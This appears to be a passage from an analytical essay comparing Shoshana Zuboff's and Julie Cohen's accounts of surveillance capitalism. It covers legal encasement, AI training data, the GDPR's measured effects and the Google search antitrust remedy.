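Zuboff has a better defence than her remark about unclaimed territories suggests. "Lawless" can mean free of democratic limits rather than free of legal rules. Aufderheide finds roughly this meaning in Nicolas Suzor's book *Lawless* (2019). Suzor objects that private companies decide behind closed doors what people can say and do online, which is the opposite of how a democracy is supposed to make law. A company could be lawless in this sense even if every court in the country enforced its terms of use.

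Parts of Zuboff's book support that reading. She writes that instrumentarian power operates "outside of democracy", and in a passage quoted in Diggit Magazine's *The age of surveillance capitalism*, she lists legal strategies among the methods firms use to keep what they have taken. Aufderheide also points out that Cohen accepts much of this, including that people are losing power and that the old ways of holding companies to account have broken down. But when Zuboff writes of territories "not yet subject to law", she is making a claim about legal rules, and Kapczynski and Cohen are right on that point.

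In her 2022 article, Zuboff gives lawmakers a much larger part. She draws on the legal scholar Anupam Chander, who found that American authorities in the 1990s "acted with deliberation" to encourage internet companies. They reduced the companies' legal risks and mostly declined to regulate the new risks the companies created. A 1997 Clinton administration policy paper called for officials to revise or eliminate laws that might hinder electronic commerce, and it left privacy largely to the industry. By 2000, most of the Federal Trade Commission's members had decided that industry self-regulation wasn't working and proposed basic federal privacy protections. Congress lost interest after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

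Zuboff now describes the firms' freedom to invade privacy as a gift from democracy, and their extraction of data as "illegitimate, illicit and perfectly legal". This is much closer to Cohen's view, because it treats that freedom as something granted. But Zuboff also still says that the absence of public law is the "keystone" of surveillance capitalism, and she describes the firms and democracy as rival orders, with law on democracy's side. That makes it hard to account for contracts and trade secrets, through which the law helps the firms. The two would also interpret lobbying differently, such as the $35.3 million that the four biggest technology companies and their allied groups spent in the first half of 2022. Zuboff takes such spending as a sign that the firms' privileges were never secure, whereas for Cohen it is ordinary legal entrepreneurship.

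The article also gives a reason, missing from Cohen's account, for calling a legal act theft. Zuboff borrows it from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that people take some rights for granted and write them down only when something threatens them. Nobody has declared a right to breathe, for example. Zuboff thinks that knowledge of one's own experience was a right of this kind, and that it had no legal protection because nobody had yet threatened it systematically. Hohfeld would say that Google's users had no legal right to their search data. Zuboff thinks they had a moral one, and an analysis of existing law can't show that she is wrong.

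### Data for training AI

Zuboff has extended the charge of theft to artificial intelligence. In the El País interview *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher*, she described AI as surveillance capitalism with "some new methodologies, but still based on theft", and said there would be no escape until democratic governments pulled themselves together.

In *Public Utility for What?*, Cohen focuses more on what companies have built from the data. She argues that American and European efforts to govern AI have concentrated on models and their uses and have paid too little attention to training datasets, where some of the most stubborn problems with generative AI begin. A few dominant companies own the largest datasets, which she thinks are quickly becoming a kind of infrastructure.

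In one respect, the word "theft" suits training data better than search logs. Nobody owned the record of a search, but copyright covers much of the text and many of the images that AI companies have collected, so their creators can ask a court whether taking them was lawful. If the creators win, they may get paid, but the same few companies could still control the datasets.

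## How new the power is and what could limit it

Zuboff sees surveillance capitalism as a break with earlier capitalism, while Cohen sees it as one part of capitalism's latest transformation. This affects what each of them wants to fix. If Google took a wrong turn around 2001, lawmakers could try to reverse it. But there may be no healthier version of capitalism to return to if Google did what capitalists usually do with a newly valuable resource.

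### A break or a further step

Zuboff compares the change to the Industrial Revolution. In a New York Times article, *You Are Now Remotely Controlled*, Zuboff (2020) argues that twentieth-century politics centred on the division of labour and on who owned the means of production. She expects this century's politics to centre on a "division of learning", meaning who gets to know things and who decides who gets to know them. In her book, she goes further and predicts that owning the means of changing people's behaviour will be the main source of capitalist wealth and power. Kapczynski agrees with critics, including the technology writer Evgeny Morozov, who say that Zuboff asserts this without defending it.

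The power Zuboff describes also has an older precedent than her account suggests. *Economies of Surveillance*, a *Harvard Law Review* essay on her book by a California Supreme Court justice and a Chicago law professor, points to the "scientific management" of Frederick Winslow Taylor and others. Factory owners used time studies, fixed tasks and efficiency payments to make their workers more predictable, and the workers fought back. So firms were measuring behaviour to control it for profit about a century before Google. The reviewers question whether the break with the past was as sharp as Zuboff says, and prefer the term "surveillance economies".

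Zuboff could reply that a time study ended when the worker went home, whereas a phone or thermostat keeps recording at home. This difference in reach and automation is real, but it doesn't show that the firms' motives changed.

Cohen's account includes older forms of control that don't depend on tracking customers. One of her examples, which Kapczynski develops, is franchising. American trademark law once restricted companies from licensing a brand without supervising what was sold under it. After those restrictions were loosened, companies like McDonald's could closely control the work of hundreds of thousands of people while denying that they employed them. Because this power is built on an intangible asset, it belongs in a history of informational capitalism, but Zuboff's theory barely covers it.

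### Which harms come first

Zuboff worries most about autonomy, people's ability to form their own intentions and act on them. Kapczynski accepts that autonomy is at risk but thinks Zuboff's focus on it hides other harms that may matter more. One is monopoly. Google and Facebook took 63 per cent of online advertising spending in 2017, and Amazon can watch what merchants sell on its site and compete with them. Another is the effect on workers. Employers use the same technology to monitor them, and there is some evidence that concentrated industries pay less.

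Price discrimination is a third harm on Kapczynski's list. Cohen describes marketers sorting people into "high-value" and "high-risk" groups to keep the high-risk group from seeing their better offers. Someone in that group loses money even though nobody has influenced her behaviour. Most of the harms on the list likewise don't require influence, so Kapczynski's case depends less than Zuboff's on the disputed evidence about whether firms can steer behaviour.

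Exposure to surveillance is also unequal. Kapczynski objects that Zuboff writes about what is happening to "us". She argues that the worst effects will fall on people such as disabled claimants cut off by automated benefit systems and defendants assessed by flawed bail software, more than on suburban teenagers absorbed in Instagram. The data company Palantir sells its profiling tools to police departments, but defendants can't afford them. Kapczynski is disappointed partly because Zuboff's 1988 book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, had shown how computers affected workers and managers differently at a pulp and paper mill.

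Zuboff does give examples of unequal exposure. In her 2020 article, she mentions Google contractors who offered homeless people of colour in Atlanta $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. She also describes a Microsoft database of ten million face images, collected without people's knowledge, that reached suppliers of surveillance equipment used against Uighurs in Xinjiang. But she uses the first example to show corporate hypocrisy and the second to show that privacy is a public matter, and she doesn't develop a theory of who suffers most. Her concern with autonomy is also less individualistic than Kapczynski suggests, because she thinks a democracy needs citizens who can make up their own minds.

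### The trouble with Apple

According to Kapczynski, Morozov objects that Zuboff's alternative is still capitalism. Zuboff favours an "advocacy-oriented" kind, with Apple as the model. Kapczynski is shocked that Zuboff, in a book written like a manifesto, dreams of a world run by firms like Apple instead of Google. Zuboff lists Apple's faults, including high prices, offshored jobs, tax evasion and illegal agreements that held down wages, but calls them "missteps", as if they had little to do with how the company makes its money.

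Kapczynski also discusses a story in Zuboff's book about Jim Ford, who came to repossess an elderly couple's car. When he learned that they had to choose between medicine and the car payments, he paid the debt himself, and money from a crowdfunding appeal later bought them a Thanksgiving turkey. Zuboff uses the story to show what people lose when software can disable a car remotely. Kapczynski responds that an economy shouldn't leave people depending on a repo man's kindness.

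The best answer Zuboff could give is that a narrower problem is easier to regulate, because a legislature can define and forbid a particular trade, but nobody knows how to legislate against capitalism. Governments already have labour, tax and competition law to deal with Apple's serious faults, however badly they use it, but they had no name for a market in predictions of human behaviour until Zuboff supplied one.

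This answer works only if the narrow target covers enough of the problem. Amazon uses its predictions about shoppers to run its own store, so it could lose the right to sell those predictions and keep most of its power over merchants and warehouse workers. I think the objection about scope still holds, even though Zuboff's narrower approach has a practical advantage.

### Zuboff's rights and bans

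Zuboff's book ends with an appeal to outrage at what companies are taking from people, which Kapczynski dismisses as a vague bromide. A more sympathetic reviewer complained that Zuboff keeps calling for regulation without saying which law to reform first, or in which country. Both complaints are fair, but *Economies of Surveillance* points out that she thinks individual resistance, such as privacy visors and signal-blocking phone cases, is not enough, and that she looks to law and the state. The reviewers worry that she says too little about the dangers of relying on the state, since governments often want the same data as companies and could abuse broad control over it.

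Her 2020 article is more specific. She wants the law to recognise "epistemic rights", which would let people decide whether any part of their lives becomes data. A company could not claim someone's face as raw material, or own and sell products computed from it. In a 2021 article for The New York Times, she calls the taking of these rights the first stage of an "epistemic coup". She would also outlaw markets in human futures, as societies already outlaw markets in organs and babies, to remove the financial reason for collecting the data. She wants lawmakers to protect new forms of collective action, as they once protected unions.

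Zuboff considers existing privacy and antitrust laws vital but insufficient. She cites the historian Thomas McCraw, who found that regulators failed when their strategies didn't suit the industry they were regulating. Antitrust law can split up a company, but she warns that this might just produce several smaller surveillance capitalists. Privacy law usually relies on individual choice, and she illustrates the problem with Delta Air Lines' trial of facial recognition at an airport in Atlanta. Delta reported that 98 per cent of about 25,000 weekly customers opted in, and that the technology saved each of them two seconds at boarding. Each choice was reasonable enough, but together such choices help make facial recognition normal for everyone.

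The same example causes trouble for epistemic rights. If individuals may decide whether their faces become data, most of Delta's passengers will presumably say yes again. The ban on prediction markets avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's consent, but lawmakers would have to say which predictions it covers. Insurers and lenders also make money by predicting what people will do, and Zuboff's comparison with organ sales doesn't help distinguish them from Google.

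By 2022 Zuboff was calling for new public institutions and charters of rights as well, though still in general terms.

### Cohen's regulators

Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed Cohen's book for Jotwell, takes the message of its conclusion, "Countermovements, Now and Then", to be that people need to invent new institutions to check economic power, because they can't simply copy the reforms that followed industrialisation. This call for new institutions is not yet a programme, but Cohen gives a reason for it. Courts and agencies depend on procedure, and their rules, which date from earlier problems, define what kinds of matters they can take up.

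Cohen came closer to one in 2021 in *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law*, a Knight Institute essay on privacy bills introduced in the Congress that had just ended. Most would have given individuals rights over their data and let them waive those rights by consenting. Cohen finds the continued faith in consent "mystifying". A user choosing settings on a screen can't change how a service works or where data goes next, and a company can often infer what the user has declined to reveal. Cohen is also sceptical of cooperatives that would manage data for their members, since shared management tends to work best in small communities with similar interests.

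Some scholars would instead give platforms a duty of loyalty to their users, like a trustee's. Cohen responds by comparing digital services to her office chair. She trusts the chair not to collapse, but if it did, a lawyer would want to discuss materials and manufacturing standards, not her relationship with the manufacturer. She wants regulators to set specific design requirements for digital services too. They could borrow audits and stress tests from banking regulation, and hire people who understand manipulative interfaces and biased algorithms.

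She would also change some legal entitlements and largely reverse platforms' immunity for what others do on their services. For instance, a platform that supplies software tools to app developers would have to ensure the tools met public standards for collecting data. She would give less weight to claims of secrecy so that the public could learn how companies handle information.

Cohen's proposals for enforcement respond to the fine Facebook received after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The fine was $5 billion, which she says was only about a month's earnings. She would make companies give up the profits from unlawful practices and spend part of the money on oversight. Executives could also be personally liable, even without proof that they knew about a particular violation.

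Cohen's plan in the Knight Institute essay is more practical than anything Zuboff offers, but she says much less about which kinds of surveillance a regulator should forbid than about what powers it needs. The bill she liked best, a draft by Senator Sherrod Brown, did prohibit some uses of personal data outright, so her position is closer to Zuboff's than it first appears. The essay also deals only with privacy and contains no comparable plan for patents or platform work, although Cohen's theory covers both.

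### Encasement

Even a well-designed law may not survive a challenge. Kapczynski argues that companies are using law to put their power beyond the reach of voters, and that Cohen mentions the methods without giving them enough attention. Kapczynski calls this "encasement", a term she borrows from the historian Quinn Slobodian, who used it for some neoliberal thinkers' efforts to have states protect markets from popular interference.

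One method is to treat trade secrets as constitutional property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this requirement could apply to trade secrets. Massachusetts later required tobacco companies to tell regulators every ingredient in their cigarettes, and let the regulators publish the lists if that could benefit public health. A federal appeals court struck the law down in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Kapczynski expects Google and Facebook to use the same argument against laws that would open up their data or algorithms. Those laws could include Cohen's transparency rules.

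Courts have not always accepted this argument. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), another federal appeals court rejected drug companies' challenge to an Oregon law on reporting drug prices. But technology companies are now trying the argument too. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, claiming that the law takes trade secrets and compels speech.

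The claim about speech is a second form of encasement. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to help it break into an iPhone used by an attacker in San Bernardino. In Kapczynski's account, Apple replied that making it write and sign code would violate the First Amendment. The FBI dropped its request before the court ruled. Kapczynski points out that Volkswagen could make a similar argument if a regulator told it to fix the software that let its diesel cars exceed emissions limits. The Apple case complicates Zuboff's view of the company, because Apple was protecting its customers' privacy with an argument that other companies could use to resist regulation.

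The Supreme Court has since left some room for regulation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression, but did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, the kind that matters most to Zuboff. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market, relying on the government's concern about data collection. That concern was about a foreign adversary, so the decision may not help defend a law aimed at Google. A ban on selling predictions would also have to survive a challenge based on *Sorrell*, the earlier decision protecting the use of prescribing data for marketing.

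The third form is the trade treaty. Article 19.11 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars the three governments from restricting the transfer of information, including personal information, across their borders for business. It allows restrictions that are necessary for a legitimate public policy and go no further than needed. Article 19.12 bars the governments from requiring companies to keep their computing facilities in the country. Kapczynski notes that Canada had required local storage of some sensitive data, such as health records, to make its own law easier to apply.

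This form may be the easiest to undo, because governments can renegotiate a treaty, while only the courts or a constitutional amendment can change a constitutional ruling. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for similar rules in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate at home. The North American agreement also calls for a joint review in 2026.

### Europe's privacy regulation

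The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for processing personal data. Zuboff's theory predicts that the GDPR will disappoint, because it leaves the market for predictions in place and companies will look for other ways to supply it. Cohen's theory predicts that consent will become a formality. In the Knight Institute essay, she describes small companies joining shared consent panels that meet the rules without giving users any say over how the services work.

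Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that more than 27,000 websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology vendors for visitors from the EU in the week after the GDPR took effect. The sites were more likely to drop small vendors, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied a company that tracked customers for online travel sites. After the GDPR, it observed 12.5 per cent fewer consumers but could follow the remaining ones for longer, and those consumers became more valuable to advertisers.

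Both theories fit the evidence fairly well. Zuboff would expect the rebound while demand for predictions continues, and the largest firms' gain fits Kapczynski's concern with monopoly. Johnson and his colleagues also found that the effect lasted among advertising vendors, the category regulators watched most closely. This gives Cohen's account some support, since it suggests that supervision matters. But consent was not quite the formality Cohen describes, because the travel company could no longer observe one consumer in eight.

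The GDPR requires companies to build data protection into their systems. Hildebrandt, in Jotwell, cites this requirement as an example of the countermovement Cohen wants, because it turns an ethical aspiration into an enforceable duty. Cohen objects that the regulation doesn't specify what the design should be, so regulators fall back on punishing companies for poor disclosure.

### Google's search data

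In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. In September 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share part of its search index and some data on users' searches and clicks with qualified competitors. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked him to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. The case is therefore better evidence of what a court will order than of how data sharing affects the market.

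For Cohen, the order would show that Google's exclusive control of its data depends on law and that a court can change it. But she warned in 2021 that antitrust remedies that spread data to more companies would make privacy worse unless lawmakers added separate protections. Her theory predicts more competition in search and possibly more surveillance. Kapczynski could count the competition as a gain in itself.

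Zuboff's theory implies that more competition would do little for users' autonomy, because rivals could sell predictions too. The details of the order support her. Mehta required Google to share search and click data but not advertising data. The shared data is useful for improving search results, which is what Google used its logs for before it discovered behavioural surplus. Competitors might use it to build better search engines, but the data-sharing requirement does not stop them or Google from selling predictions about their users.
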